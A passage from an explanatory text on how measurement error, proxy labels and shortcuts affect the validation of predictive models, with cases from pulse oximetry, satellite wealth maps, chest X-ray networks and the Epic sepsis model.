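Luijken and colleagues simulated patients to see how large these effects can be. Each one-unit rise in X multiplied the odds of the outcome by about four. They fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 patients and tested it on 2,000 others, repeating the test 10,000 times in each scenario. X had a standard deviation of 1, and the random error in each data set had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2. In the test data, they also varied θ between 0.5 and 2 and added a shift of 0 or 0.25. Versions with two inputs and with differential error brought the total to 432 scenarios.

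When the model had one input, measured the same way in both data sets, the AUC averaged 0.70 in each and the calibration slope was 1.00. When the test data were noisier, the AUC fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on θ, and the median calibration slope was between 0.25 and 0.43. When the test data were more precise, the AUC rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, but the slope was between 2.2 and 3.2. The shift of 0.25 made the predicted risks too high but did not change the AUC.

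These conditions are severe, since an error with a standard deviation of 2 is twice as variable as X itself. The damage was also smaller when the model had a second, consistently measured input, so it would probably be smaller in most clinical models, which use several inputs.

Clinical trials measure blood pressure by averaging several readings taken under standard conditions, a procedure that busy clinics often skip. A model validated on trial data may therefore rank patients better in validation than in practice. Luijken and colleagues recommend fitting and testing models on measurements taken the way they are in the clinics where the model will be used, even if more precise measurements exist.

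External validation cannot distinguish changes in measurement from changes in patients. If blood pressure predicts strokes less well at a second hospital, the patients there may differ, or the nurses may measure less carefully, and the regression coefficients look the same either way. Readers can judge between these explanations only if the original study and the validation study both report how they measured each input.

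### Predicting the damage before use

Sometimes developers and validators measured an input the same way, but clinics will measure it differently. No validation result then covers the model's use in clinics, but the effect can be estimated in advance. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) describes how. Researchers state what the model should predict and how clinics will measure its inputs, and compare this with the validation study. They choose one input whose measurement will change, write down the equation for W, and search the literature for plausible values of ψ, θ and σ. They then use the equation to alter that input in the validation data, score the model again, and report the range of results.

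One example is a model that predicts the risk of developing type 2 diabetes within six years from age, BMI and two blood tests. The validation data came from 15,464 people examined at a Japanese hospital, where staff had presumably measured height and weight. The model predicted about twice as many cases as occurred, so the researchers recalibrated it before examining what would happen if clinics calculated BMI from the height and weight patients reported. Published comparisons suggested a ψ between −1 and 0, a θ between 0.9 and 1, and a σ of up to 1.5.

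The AUC hardly changed. The predicted risks were more likely to be too high, by a factor of about 1.5 in the extreme cases. Since the average predicted risk was about 1%, the team judged that the overestimation was unlikely to change anyone's treatment and that a new study with self-reported BMI was probably not worth its cost. The same factor could matter a good deal for a disease where many patients are close to a treatment threshold.

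The analysis changes one input at a time, although clinics may also differ in other ways, such as how long patients fast before a glucose test. It assumes that the error is not differential and that clinics measure less precisely than the validation study did. It also requires an earlier comparison of the two measurements. If there is none, Luijken and colleagues suggest making that comparison directly, which is likely to be less work than validating the whole model in the clinic.

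### Pulse oximetry

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines light through the skin to estimate how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood carries oxygen. The reference measurement requires blood from an artery, so hospitals rely on the oximeter for most patients. Models that use hospital records therefore receive its reading as the oxygen level. In the notation above, the arterial value is X and the reading is W.

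*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two measurements in 87,971 hospital encounters from five American databases. The researchers paired the first arterial sample of each encounter with the closest oximeter reading from the preceding five minutes. A patient had hidden hypoxaemia if the arterial value was below 88% but the oximeter showed 88% or more. Hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 6.9% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, and 4.9% of both Asian and white patients.

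The same pulse oximeter reading carries a different risk of hidden hypoxaemia in different groups. At readings of 93% to 96%, 10.9% of Black patients had hidden hypoxaemia, compared with 6.5% of white patients. White patients had a 5% risk at a reading of 94%, while Black patients had the same risk at 97%.

Most of these patients were in intensive care. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, studied ordinary wards in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals, using 30,039 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings taken within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92% or more, the arterial value was below 88% in 19.6% of pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of pairs from white patients. The oximeter read too high by an average of 4.0 points in Black patients (standard deviation 7.3) and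 2.3 points in white patients (standard deviation 6.6).

This resembles a change of measurement between settings, except that the differently measured groups are patients in the same ward. A model fitted mostly to white patients would learn what a reading of 94% means for them and apply that meaning to everyone. The error isn't differential in the sense defined earlier, which compares people with and without the outcome.

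Doctors choose which patients to test for arterial blood oxygen, so the patients in these studies are not typical. In the five databases, white patients had an arterial sample in 5.6% of encounters and Black patients in 2.8%. Testing Black patients only when they are more seriously ill could exaggerate the gap. But in the Veterans hospitals the testing rates were close, at 1.7 and 1.5 samples per 1,000 days with an oximeter reading, and the gap remained. Valbuena and colleagues add that selective testing could explain their result only if doctors were better at suspecting hidden hypoxaemia in Black patients while testing them less often.

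There is good evidence that hidden hypoxaemia is more common in Black patients than in white patients. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024) pooled 15 studies in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* and estimated that it was 1.67 times as common (95% interval 1.47 to 1.90). Its prevalence in any one hospital is much less certain. The pooled figure for Black patients was 9.5%, but a similar future study could plausibly find anything from 1% to 52%. All the studies relied on recorded race, which is a proxy for skin colour.

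Testing a model against oximeter readings cannot reveal errors in the readings themselves. Suppose that hospital records count a patient as hypoxaemic when the oximeter reading is below 88%, and that a model has to identify these patients. Among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients with readings of 93% to 96%, the records list none as hypoxaemic, so a model that flags nobody scores 100% in both groups. At the rates found by Wong and colleagues, arterial samples would show that it missed 109 of the Black patients and 65 of the white patients. Splitting the results by race doesn't help, because the same error is in both the input and the label.

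Validating the model against a label that does not come from the oximeter, such as death, would be more informative. It might show that the predicted risks were too low for Black patients at a given oximeter reading. It could not show that the oximeter was the reason, because unequal treatment or an unrecorded illness could produce the same pattern.

### Proxy labels

In the hypoxaemia example, the oximeter supplied both the input and the label, and an error in the label is more dangerous. A model can still predict the real outcome correctly from a proxy input with a stable error, as in the second row of the table. When the label is a proxy with a stable error, the model learns to predict the proxy instead of the real outcome, and the test measures how well it predicts the proxy.

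The standard example is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of models that predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical need. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a case where the choice of label led to racial disparities in access to health resources. To see how this can happen, suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has trouble getting to a doctor and so her care costs half as much. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank her as less in need. It would score very well on held-out cost data, and more data or a better algorithm would only bring its predictions closer to the wrong target.

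Labels can also depend on earlier decisions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's costs while improving her health, so cost and need move in opposite directions. In other cases, the records lack the outcome of the option that was not chosen.

The gap between a proxy label and the real outcome is sometimes confined to a few inputs. Bastani compared a model that predicted clicks with one that predicted purchases, using hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. The models were very similar, except that a high price discouraged purchases far more than clicks. A site that recommended the hotels people were likely to click on would therefore recommend ones that were too expensive.

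Bastani's remedy first fits a model to the plentiful proxy labels, then uses a small sample of true outcomes to estimate only how a model of the true outcomes would differ from it, with a method that sets most of the differences to zero. This needs far fewer true outcomes than fitting a new model if the proxy is wrong in its relation to only a few inputs, but the advantage disappears if it is slightly wrong in its relation to every input.

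### Checks on a proxy and what they miss

The most direct check is to measure X and W together in a subsample of the people on whom the model will be used. Regressing W on X gives estimates of ψ, θ and σ, which researchers can put into the formulas above. The correlation between X and W isn't enough, because it would be perfect even if the instrument always read 10 points too high.

The subsample has to be large enough to answer the question. With the standard deviations from the Veterans study, 100 independent pairs from each group would give a standard error of about 1.0 point for the difference in average error between Black and white patients, so the actual difference of 1.7 points could easily be missed. With 400 pairs from each group, the standard error would be about 0.5.

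A large subsample can still mislead if staff chose who was in it. Valbuena and colleagues estimated that oximeters missed 573,000 more instances of hypoxaemia in Black patients over the study period than if the devices had worked as well as they did in white patients. The team assumed that the 54 million readings without an arterial sample had the same errors as the 24,009 with one, and warns that the estimate will be off if this assumption is wrong.

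The reference measurement can also be wrong. Valbuena and colleagues excluded values below 70% to avoid mistaking blood from a vein for arterial blood, but some mislabelled samples may have remained and raised the rate of apparent hypoxaemia in both groups.

One paired measurement is not enough to establish how far to trust the proxy for a given patient. Among patients whose first pair of measurements showed no hidden hypoxaemia, a second pair on the same day showed it in 2.5% of white patients and 6.5% of Black patients.

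Proxy error should also be estimated separately for each subgroup, because an average over everyone mostly reflects the largest group. According to Wong and colleagues, American rules from 2013 required tests of new oximeters to include at least two people with darkly pigmented skin. Two people are too few to estimate a standard deviation or compare it with another group's. Subgroup checks are also limited to recorded groups. Hospitals seldom record skin colour, so these studies could not measure how error varied with skin colour among Black patients.

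When X cannot be measured, as with medical need, researchers can compare the proxy with several other outcomes. Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison to find out whether hidden hypoxaemia mattered. Patients who had it also had higher levels of lactate in the blood, a sign of poor oxygen supply, and more organ failure a day later. They died in hospital more often too. Among white patients, 26.1% of those with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital, compared with 15.0% of those without. This agreement is evidence that the arterial measurement detects something the oximeter misses, but Wong and colleagues could not tell whether low oxygen had harmed these patients or serious illness had disturbed the readings.

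Comparing a proxy with several outcomes can still miss an error that the outcomes share. Hospital admissions, recorded diagnoses and costs all depend on whether a patient can get to a doctor, so a measure of need could agree with all three and still be too low for people with poor access. These checks also test only whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. A shortcut, which predicts the label for reasons that do not hold elsewhere, can be measured perfectly and so pass them all.

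### The proxymate framework

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues at Meta, July 2026) describes a software package that puts many of these checks in a fixed order. The package is designed for proxy outcomes, such as a classifier's verdict used in place of an expert's, not for proxy inputs. It needs some cases with both the proxy and the real outcome, and examines them at four levels.

| Level | Question | Response to a failure |
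|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with both values resemble the whole population? | Give more weight to under-represented kinds of case |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome case by case? | Subtract the average error or recalibrate; replace a proxy that ranks cases badly |
| Estimate | Do proxy and outcome give the same average or total? | Correct the estimate by the gap found in the paired cases |
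| Domain | Has the relation held across earlier periods, places or experiments? | Adjust for the usual bias, or widen the interval |

The correction at the estimate level is prediction-powered inference. It takes the proxy's average over the whole population and adds the difference between the true average and the proxy's average in the paired cases:

corrected estimate = proxy average (all cases) + [true average (paired cases) − proxy average (paired cases)].

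This correction removes the proxy's bias if the paired cases represent the population. Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting an already adequate proxy increases the mean squared error, because the bracketed term adds noise without removing any bias. The package therefore runs its checks before correcting anything.

One of Meta's teams wanted to estimate what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts and judged 31.9% of those they reviewed to be scams, but most of the reviewed accounts came from a queue of flagged accounts. Weighting the reviewed accounts to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. The team was considering three proxies, one based on human review and two on language models. They had looked good on the flagged accounts, but after weighting they detected only 17% to 32%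 of scams.

For the proxy based on human review, prediction-powered inference lowered the estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%. This was still more than three times the weighted estimate of 3.0%, because the reviewed accounts did not represent the platform. The weighted estimate is not reliable either, since it depended heavily on a few accounts with large weights. The team rejected all three proxies.

In another case, a team needed to know how its experiments affected customer non-payment, which takes more than 60 days to become clear. It used a model's immediate prediction of non-payment as a proxy and compared predicted with actual effects in 27 treatment groups from 22 past experiments. The predictions were too poor to use for decisions about individual customers. Across the treatment groups, though, the actual effect rose by 0.98 for each unit of predicted effect, with an R² of 0.82.

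The predicted and real effects had the same sign in 23 of the 27 groups. When Darmon and colleagues predicted each group's effect from the other groups, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of the measured effects. They concluded that the proxy could show whether a change helped or hurt but not by how much. Meta now uses it in about 300 experiments a year, and some of the resulting decisions will be wrong because the proxy sometimes gets the sign wrong, as it did in four of the groups.

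Meta altered the figures in both cases to protect confidential information but says it preserved their relative sizes. Of the six uses that Darmon and colleagues describe, four ended with a proxy in use and two with every candidate rejected. The rejections show that the package can stop a bad proxy, but measuring how often an accepted proxy led to the right decision would require waiting for the real outcomes of experiments that relied on it.

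The package tests one proxy against one outcome and assumes that the outcome is correct. If Obermeyer's hospitals had used it to compare an early estimate of cost with the final cost, the estimate could have passed at every level without anyone learning that cost was a poor measure of need. The domain level also requires data from earlier domains. Darmon and colleagues consider its results unreliable with fewer than five and usually stable with ten or more. That standard is hard to meet for proxies that have to work across countries and years, such as satellite images used to estimate wealth. Even data from many earlier domains describe only past conditions, so a proxy used to monitor a model in service needs new paired measurements from time to time.

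## Satellite images as a proxy for wealth, across countries and years

Governments and aid agencies usually identify poor places by interviewing people at home. A Demographic and Health Survey (DHS), one of the main sources of such data, typically costs $1.5 to 2 million for one country, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of wealth or spending, while satellites photograph the same villages about once a week. Researchers have trained models to estimate wealth from these images. Because surveys exist for many countries and years, researchers can test separately whether the images work as a proxy for wealth, whether they still work in a new country, and whether they still work in a later year.

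### How the models work

*Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) took its labels from DHS interviews with more than 500,000 households in 23 African countries. The interviews covered possessions and housing, such as radios, cars, floors and toilets. The researchers combined the answers into one wealth index, the weighted sum that varies most between households, and averaged it over each of 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods. This label is itself a proxy. In the few surveys that also recorded spending, the index explained about half of the variation in spending between villages.

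The model uses two images of a 6.7 km square for each village. One is a daytime image from the Landsat satellites, in visible and infrared light, with each pixel set to its median over three years to remove clouds and seasonal changes. The other records light at night. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on each kind of image and combined the two in a final regression. To protect privacy, the survey shifts published positions by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside, so some images may not show the village.

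Studies in this field report two scores that are easy to confuse. The first, r², is the squared correlation between predicted and measured wealth. The second is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the measured wealth of place i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average measured wealth. If a model's predictions were perfect except that each was one standard deviation too high, r² would be 1 and R² would be 0. The difference is much like that between discrimination and calibration.

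### Early results

In 2016, Jean and colleagues found a way to train a wealth model on few surveys. They first trained a network to predict night lights from daytime images, which are plentiful, and then used the image features it had learned to predict wealth in Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. In *Poverty Prediction with Public Landsat 7 Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning*, Perez, Azzari and colleagues (2017) report an average r² of 0.54 for this method when it predicted wealth in a country left out of training. Their own versions, which used free Landsat images, reached 0.63 to 0.65, but a model that used only each place's brightness at night reached 0.66.

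Yeh and colleagues raised the average r² to 0.70 in countries left out of training, and no country fell below 0.50. Daytime images alone and night lights alone did almost equally well.

Predicting change was much harder. Where the combined surveys covered the same or neighbouring villages at two dates, the images explained only 15% to 17% of the variation in how much the wealth index had changed. An index built directly from changes in possessions was easier to predict, with an r² of 0.35 for villages and about 0.5 for district averages. Night lights had mapped wealth about as well as the images, but they explained less than 1% of the change in the wealth index, probably because they hardly varied over time in these places.

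Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, because the average change was only 0.08 standard deviations of the index and errors in the two surveys could easily hide it. The villages held out for the tests of change were also in countries that the model had trained on, so even the 0.5 figure does not apply to a new country.

### Four tests of the same kind of model

How well a satellite model seems to work depends on what the researchers keep out of its training data.

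| Test | What is new in the test data | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | The village | Country, period, often part of the image |
| Spatially blocked hold-out | The village and its surroundings | Country, period |
| Leave one country out | The country | Period |
| Later year | The year | Countries |

With a random hold-out, a test village may lie 3 km from a training village, so their images overlap. This is a mild form of the leakage that duplicate X-rays cause. Yeh and colleagues prevented it with spatial blocking. They grouped villages with overlapping images and kept each whole group in either the training data or the test data.

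A blocked test is stricter than a random hold-out, but it can underestimate a map's accuracy. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, chose random hold-outs partly because agencies often use these maps to fill the gaps between surveyed places. If the surveyed villages are a random sample of a country's villages, an unsurveyed village is about as close to a surveyed one as a held-out village is to a training one, so blocking would make the map look worse than it is.

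Leaving a whole country out of training tests the model on a new population. Building materials, crops and settlement patterns differ between countries, so similar images can correspond to different levels of wealth. Perez and colleagues found that accuracy in a new country fell most in its poorer areas. Their model predicted wealth among the poorest places much better than night lights did, but only when the training data could include other places in the same country.

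Yeh and colleagues' 70% is an average of scores calculated within each country, so it shows that the model can rank villages in an unfamiliar country, but not that it predicts the country's overall wealth correctly. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) tested both in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, using surveys from 34 African countries. When the training data included the test country and year, r² was 0.68 and R² was 0.64. When the country was left out, r² stayed above 0.65, but the researchers report that the predicted wealth levels carried over less well.

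### Predicting a later year

*KidSat* (Sharma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 33,608 satellite images of 19 countries in eastern and southern Africa. The outcome is the percentage of children who are severely deprived in housing, water, sanitation, nutrition, health or education. In the spatial test, models predict this percentage for a random fifth of the survey locations. In the temporal test, they train on surveys up to 2019 and predict results from 2020 to 2022.

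The table gives each model's average error in percentage points. MOSAIKS summarises an image with fixed random filters, DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model, and SatMAE is one trained on satellite images. Fine-tuning means further training on the survey answers. Landsat and Sentinel-2 are the satellites that took the images.

| Method | Held-out places | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average everywhere | 29.3 | 31.8 |
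| Interpolate from coordinates | 24.4 | 56.6 |
| MOSAIKS, Sentinel-2 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| DINOv2, Sentinel-2 | 20.1 | 26.0 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, Sentinel-2 | 18.4 | 28.6 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, Landsat | 20.4 | 25.7 |
| SatMAE fine-tuned, Landsat | 21.3 | 33.8 |

Every method did worse on the later years, and the fine-tuned SatMAE with Landsat images did worse than predicting the average for every place. The best of the nine image models on held-out places ranked fifth on later years. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on Sentinel-2 images lowered its error on held-out places but raised it on later years, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to overfitting the historical data.

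The temporal test used a single split, so the smaller differences in that column of the table may be due to chance. Its test years also coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made them unusually hard to predict. The spatial test is an easy test of generalization to a new population, because Sharma and colleagues held out random locations and never a whole country.

Zheng and colleagues found that earlier satellite models also degraded over time, and designed theirs, called Tempov, to avoid this. They first trained this foundation model on three million pairs of unlabelled Landsat images, then adapted it with a small number of labels. Each pair showed one place in two seasons of the same year. The training pushed the model towards representing both images in the same way, so that rain and harvests would affect its predictions less than new roads and buildings.

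They tested it in Malawi and Mozambique, where two censuses ten years apart recorded the wealth of the same places. Much had changed between the censuses. Using the older one to predict the newer gives an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where assigning every place the new average would have been more accurate.

| Tempov's R² | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in the earlier census | 0.87 | 0.74 |
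| Wealth in the later census | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Change between censuses | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Change, with 5% of the earlier labels | 0.31 | 0.29 |

When predicting changes in wealth, the competing models often did little better than chance. Tempov did much better, but its advantage depended on labels from both dates. In the last row, the researchers trained it on the full later census and only 5% of the earlier one, and it explained less than a third of the change. They also trained models on older data to predict wealth up to a decade later. Tempov again did best. Its accuracy fell when the older labels came from a sparse survey, but adding labels from 5% of the later census restored it. Tempov's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the change results cover two neighbouring countries.

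### Shrinkage toward the mean

Even in countries and years included in the training data, satellite models tend to overestimate the wealth of poor places and underestimate that of rich ones. This happens because a model that minimises squared error should predict the average wealth of places whose images look alike, and these averages vary less than wealth itself.

The size of the effect follows from R². Let k be the slope of a regression of predicted wealth ŷ on true wealth y. If ŷ is exactly the average for each kind of image, the covariance of ŷ and y equals the variance of ŷ, so

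k = Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(y) = Var(ŷ)/Var(y) = R².

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained models on African survey data with an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and measured an average slope of 0.79, close to what the formula gives. Two places that differ by 10 points on the wealth index will therefore differ by about 7.9 points in the predictions, on average. (In the earlier equation for measurement error, with true wealth as X and the prediction as W, this is a θ of 0.79.)

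Such a model can still be well calibrated. Places with a predicted wealth of 40 may have an average true wealth of 40, even though the model's predictions for places with a true wealth of 80 average less than 80.

Shrinkage leads researchers to underestimate a programme's effect when they use the predictions to evaluate it. If the programme raises wealth by 10 points, they will estimate about 7.9. Pettersson and colleagues show that researchers can correct this by estimating the slope k and intercept m on held-out surveys and replacing each prediction ŷ with (ŷ − m)/k. In their simulation, the estimated effects rose by 0.54 for each unit of true effect before the correction and by 1.01 after it.

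The correction also magnifies the random errors in the predictions, and it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that these errors are unrelated to the programme. If families spend a cash grant on radios and phones, their wealth index rises but their village looks the same from above, and dividing by k can't recover an effect that the images don't show.

Two other remedies each have a drawback. Changing the training objective to penalise shrinkage brought the slope to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70. Prediction-powered inference, the correction that Meta's package uses, requires new survey labels from the places under study. Pettersson and colleagues think new DHS labels are unlikely after the cuts to USAID, the American agency that funded the surveys.

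### Urban and rural errors in aid targeting

Aiken and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Peru and the United States. Their satellite model under-predicted urban wealth and over-predicted rural wealth in all ten. Urban areas are richer on average, so shrinkage toward the mean could alone explain this.

To test whether the images added errors of their own, the researchers built a noised-wealth baseline by adding random noise to each place's measured wealth, with the same mean squared error as the satellite predictions. The baseline is as inaccurate as the model but uses no images, so its errors can't come from mistaking dense buildings for wealth. The noise averages zero and leaves each group's mean wealth unchanged, but it changes the ranking of places. A place at the bottom can only move up, so poorer rural places tend to rise and richer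 urban ones to fall.

In most countries the satellite model also ranked rural places too high, though usually by less than the baseline did. In the Philippines and the United States it ranked them too low, while the baseline ranked them too high. Random error can't explain that reversal. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the model relies heavily on how built-up a place looks and so misses poor people in towns. In the other countries, this fault may partly offset shrinkage.

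Further evidence suggests that the model relies on urbanisation. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 across a whole country, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places. A national score can therefore be a poor guide for a programme that operates only in cities.

The researchers then simulated an aid programme for the poorest 20% of places. The satellite maps correctly identified 54% to 71% of them, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. In eight countries, rural areas tended to receive 1 to 5 percentage points too little aid, while in the Philippines and the United States they received 2 to 3 points too much.

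Dividing every prediction by k would not change which places receive aid, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. Aiken and colleagues instead shifted urban and rural predictions separately, so that each group had the right average. This countered the shrinkage and often brought the allocation closer to the right one. But it sends more aid to rural areas, which can make the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico the correction went too far. Setting a separate poverty threshold for each group worked better. Both methods required reliable records of which places were urban, and neither helped much when the researchers had to predict this from the images too.

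### Matching the test to the claim

An agency that wants to rank places within a surveyed country can rely on a test against held-out data from the same country and period. If its programme covers only urban or only rural areas, it needs separate scores for the two. To compare countries, it needs to test the model on whole countries left out of training and check the predicted wealth levels, because a model can have a high r² within each country and still make large errors in national averages.

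To show that a model predicts changes in wealth, researchers need to test it against measured changes. Suppose that wealth varies between places with a standard deviation of 1, and that over ten years each place's wealth changes by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A model that gave the correct wealth for the first year and repeated the same values ten years later would have an R² of 0.86 in the later year but explain none of the change.

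Zheng and colleagues used Tempov to map wealth across all of Africa in 2015 and 2025, and the change between those years. They report an R² of 0.63 for the continental model, but in that test the training data included other places from the same country and year. The training data had no 2025 surveys from any country. Angola's only survey dates from 2011, and many countries had none. The researchers also compared the map of change with national income trends in eight countries and found broad agreement, but national trends can't show whether the map is right about differences within a country. Estimating wealth in an Angolan district in 2025 requires the model to predict over more than a decade, and it has been tested over about that span only in Malawi and Mozambique.

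## Cases from outside the training population

Leaving a whole country out of training shows how well a satellite model works on a population that its developers did not sample. Medical researchers do something similar when they test a finished model at another hospital. Medicine has more evidence of this kind than any other field, although many medical models are never tested this way.

### What makes a data set external

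An external validation may use data from another site, or from the same site in a later period (temporal validation). The measurements may come from different equipment. The case mix, or the mix of patients by age, severity of illness and other characteristics, may also differ, since a specialist centre and a small local hospital treat different people. Moving to a new hospital often changes all of these at once.

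A random sample of records from ten hospitals is not an external test set if the training data include other records from the same ten, because the model can use patterns specific to those hospitals. Researchers with data from several hospitals can instead leave out one hospital at a time, train on the rest and test on the one left out. Every test patient then comes from a hospital absent from the training data, although hospitals that contribute to one registry may resemble each other more than they resemble hospitals outside it.

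### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first such tests on neural networks that read X-rays. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network to find signs of pneumonia using the NIH images, another using the Mount Sinai images and a third using both.

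In three of five comparisons, the AUC was significantly lower on images from elsewhere than on held-out images from the training hospitals. The networks trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images each did worse on the other's images. The AUC of a network trained on both fell from 0.931 on images from those two hospital systems to 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The other two comparisons found no significant difference between the single-system networks' results in their own hospital systems and in Indiana. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. The 95% interval for the combined network's AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

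The combined network had the best held-out score of the three, probably in part because it could tell the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise where an image came from, it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Among other features, it used the labels that mark left and right on an X-ray.

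This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information, so the team ran an experiment. They drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the systems. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system as in the other, the AUC rose on held-out images but not in Indiana. The training sets were built to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from, so this is good evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

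### Shortcuts

In the study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. It predicted pneumonia only while the two hospital systems had very different rates of the disease.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. They often took COVID-19 images from one source and images of other pneumonia from another. Some used pneumonia images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A network could therefore separate the two groups by rib cage size.

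In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images Based on Confounders*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network on COVID-19 images from Hannover in Germany and images of other pneumonia from the NIH. The AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from these two sources, though there were only 30 of them. It was 0.38 on images from Spanish sources and American sources other than the NIH.

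An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a COVID-19 patient below a patient with other pneumonia. In the training data, the two classes came from entirely different sources, so any trace of how a hospital had processed its images would distinguish them. If the new COVID-19 images looked more like the NIH's images than Hannover's, the network would rank them below the images of other pneumonia.

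The team then took both classes from the same regional health system in Valencia, where one group had prepared all the images the same way. The held-out AUC fell to 0.96 and the AUC on unseen sources rose to 0.63. Using similar sources therefore weakened the shortcuts but did not remove them. Shortcuts remained even though the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs in both experiments to cut out dates and letters near the edges. Of 15 earlier results that Ben Ahmed and colleagues list, only one came from a test on an unseen source.

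Medical treatment can also create a shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube (a chest drain) to let the trapped air out. An X-ray taken afterwards may show both the collapsed lung and the drain. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise collapsed lungs using CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They compared test sets in which all, half or none of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. No patient without a collapsed lung had one.

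| Collapsed lungs with a drain | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The networks did worst on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for a diagnosis. The table also shows how external validation can miss a shortcut. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so this shortcut still works at a new site. If the developers had reported the AUC of 0.81 for the mixed CheXpert images, and a second team had then tested the network on NIH images in which every collapsed lung had a drain, the second team would also have found 0.81 and might have concluded that the network performed just as well at the new site.

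Newer models that learn from both images and written reports may have the same weakness. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these models by attaching small classifiers to 17 points in its image network. For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap is much smaller than the one on CheXpert, but the comparison is different. Almost half of the test images without a collapsed lung were labelled as having a drain, so the presence of a drain could not separate the two classes within the group with drains.

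Confidence in the predictions changed sharply in the later layers of the network, as it had in an earlier experiment with artificial shortcuts confined to one spot in the image. The predictions were also overconfident. Pedersen and colleagues call these results signs of shortcuts but urge caution, because the data contained errors. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible, and one of their collections of chest X-rays included a picture of a skull.

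### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which sells software for hospital records, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) write in *All models are local* that Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Later studies found an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64.

The best known of these is a 2021 validation by Wong, Otles and colleagues at a large academic hospital. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, the AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by enough to justify so many alerts if doctors relied on it to find sepsis.

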